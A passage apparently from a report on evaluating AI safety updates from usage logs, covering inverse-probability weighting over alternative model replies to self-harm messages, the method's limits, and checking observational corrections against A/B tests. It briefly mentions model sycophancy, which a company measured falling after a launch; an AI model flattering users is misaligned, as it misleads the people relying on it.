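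Suppose an analyst wants to know whether suggesting that a user contact a friend makes them less likely to send another message about self-harm. People in crisis may receive this suggestion more often, which would bias a simple comparison. The analyst instead uses cases where the model produced two replies, only one of which contains the suggestion. The user's distress may affect which pair of replies the model produces, but chance decides which reply the user sees. If both were equally likely to be shown, the analyst can compare users who saw the suggestion with users who saw the alternative. Otherwise, the analyst weights each case by 1 divided by the probability of showing the reply that the user saw. A reply with a 75% chance gets a weight of 1/0.75, and a reply with a 25% chance gets a weight of 1/0.25.

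This design works even when the logs don't record how distressed anyone is. Every user receives a reply that the system could have produced anyway, so the design largely avoids the ethical problem of a holdout. If a company can't obtain the probabilities, it can estimate them by generating several more replies to each message and counting how many contain the suggestion.

The estimate includes the effect of whatever tends to accompany the suggestion, such as a warmer tone in replies that mention a friend. The method also can't compare two models when the new one never produces the kind of reply that the old one did. It can show whether a behaviour that the update made more common is good for users, which is a narrower question than how much harm the update prevented.

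### Testing a correction against an experiment

The most direct way to test a correction is to apply it to a launch that also had a randomised comparison. The analyst sets the holdout aside, estimates the effect from the remaining logs, and compares the estimate with the experiment's result. No AI company appears to have published such a test for a safety change.

The nearest evidence comes from a 21-month experiment by the music service Pandora on the number of advertisements. According to Sigerson and colleagues, researchers compared its results with those of many observational methods, including ones that followed the same users over time or adjusted for many recorded characteristics. These methods often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect and sometimes got its direction wrong. Advertising on a music service differs greatly from self-harm on a chatbot, and Sigerson and colleagues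 do not list negative controls among the methods, but the result is still a reason to doubt any correction that nobody has checked against an experiment.

A biased estimate can still support a good decision. Two organisations at the workshop reported that predictions from observational data usually led to the same launch decisions as long-term results would have. Such predictions may be enough for a company deciding whether to keep an update, but they wouldn't justify announcing a 65% reduction.

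Companies that already run A/B tests could check their before-and-after estimates against the test results with little extra work. OpenAI, for instance, measured the fall in sycophancy with A/B tests in 2025, and could have calculated a before-and-after estimate for the same launch, with and without a negative control correction. One success would be weak evidence about the next launch, which might coincide with a new grader or a different shift in users. After a few dozen launches, the company would know how large the errors in its corrected estimates usually are, and could widen its published intervals to match.
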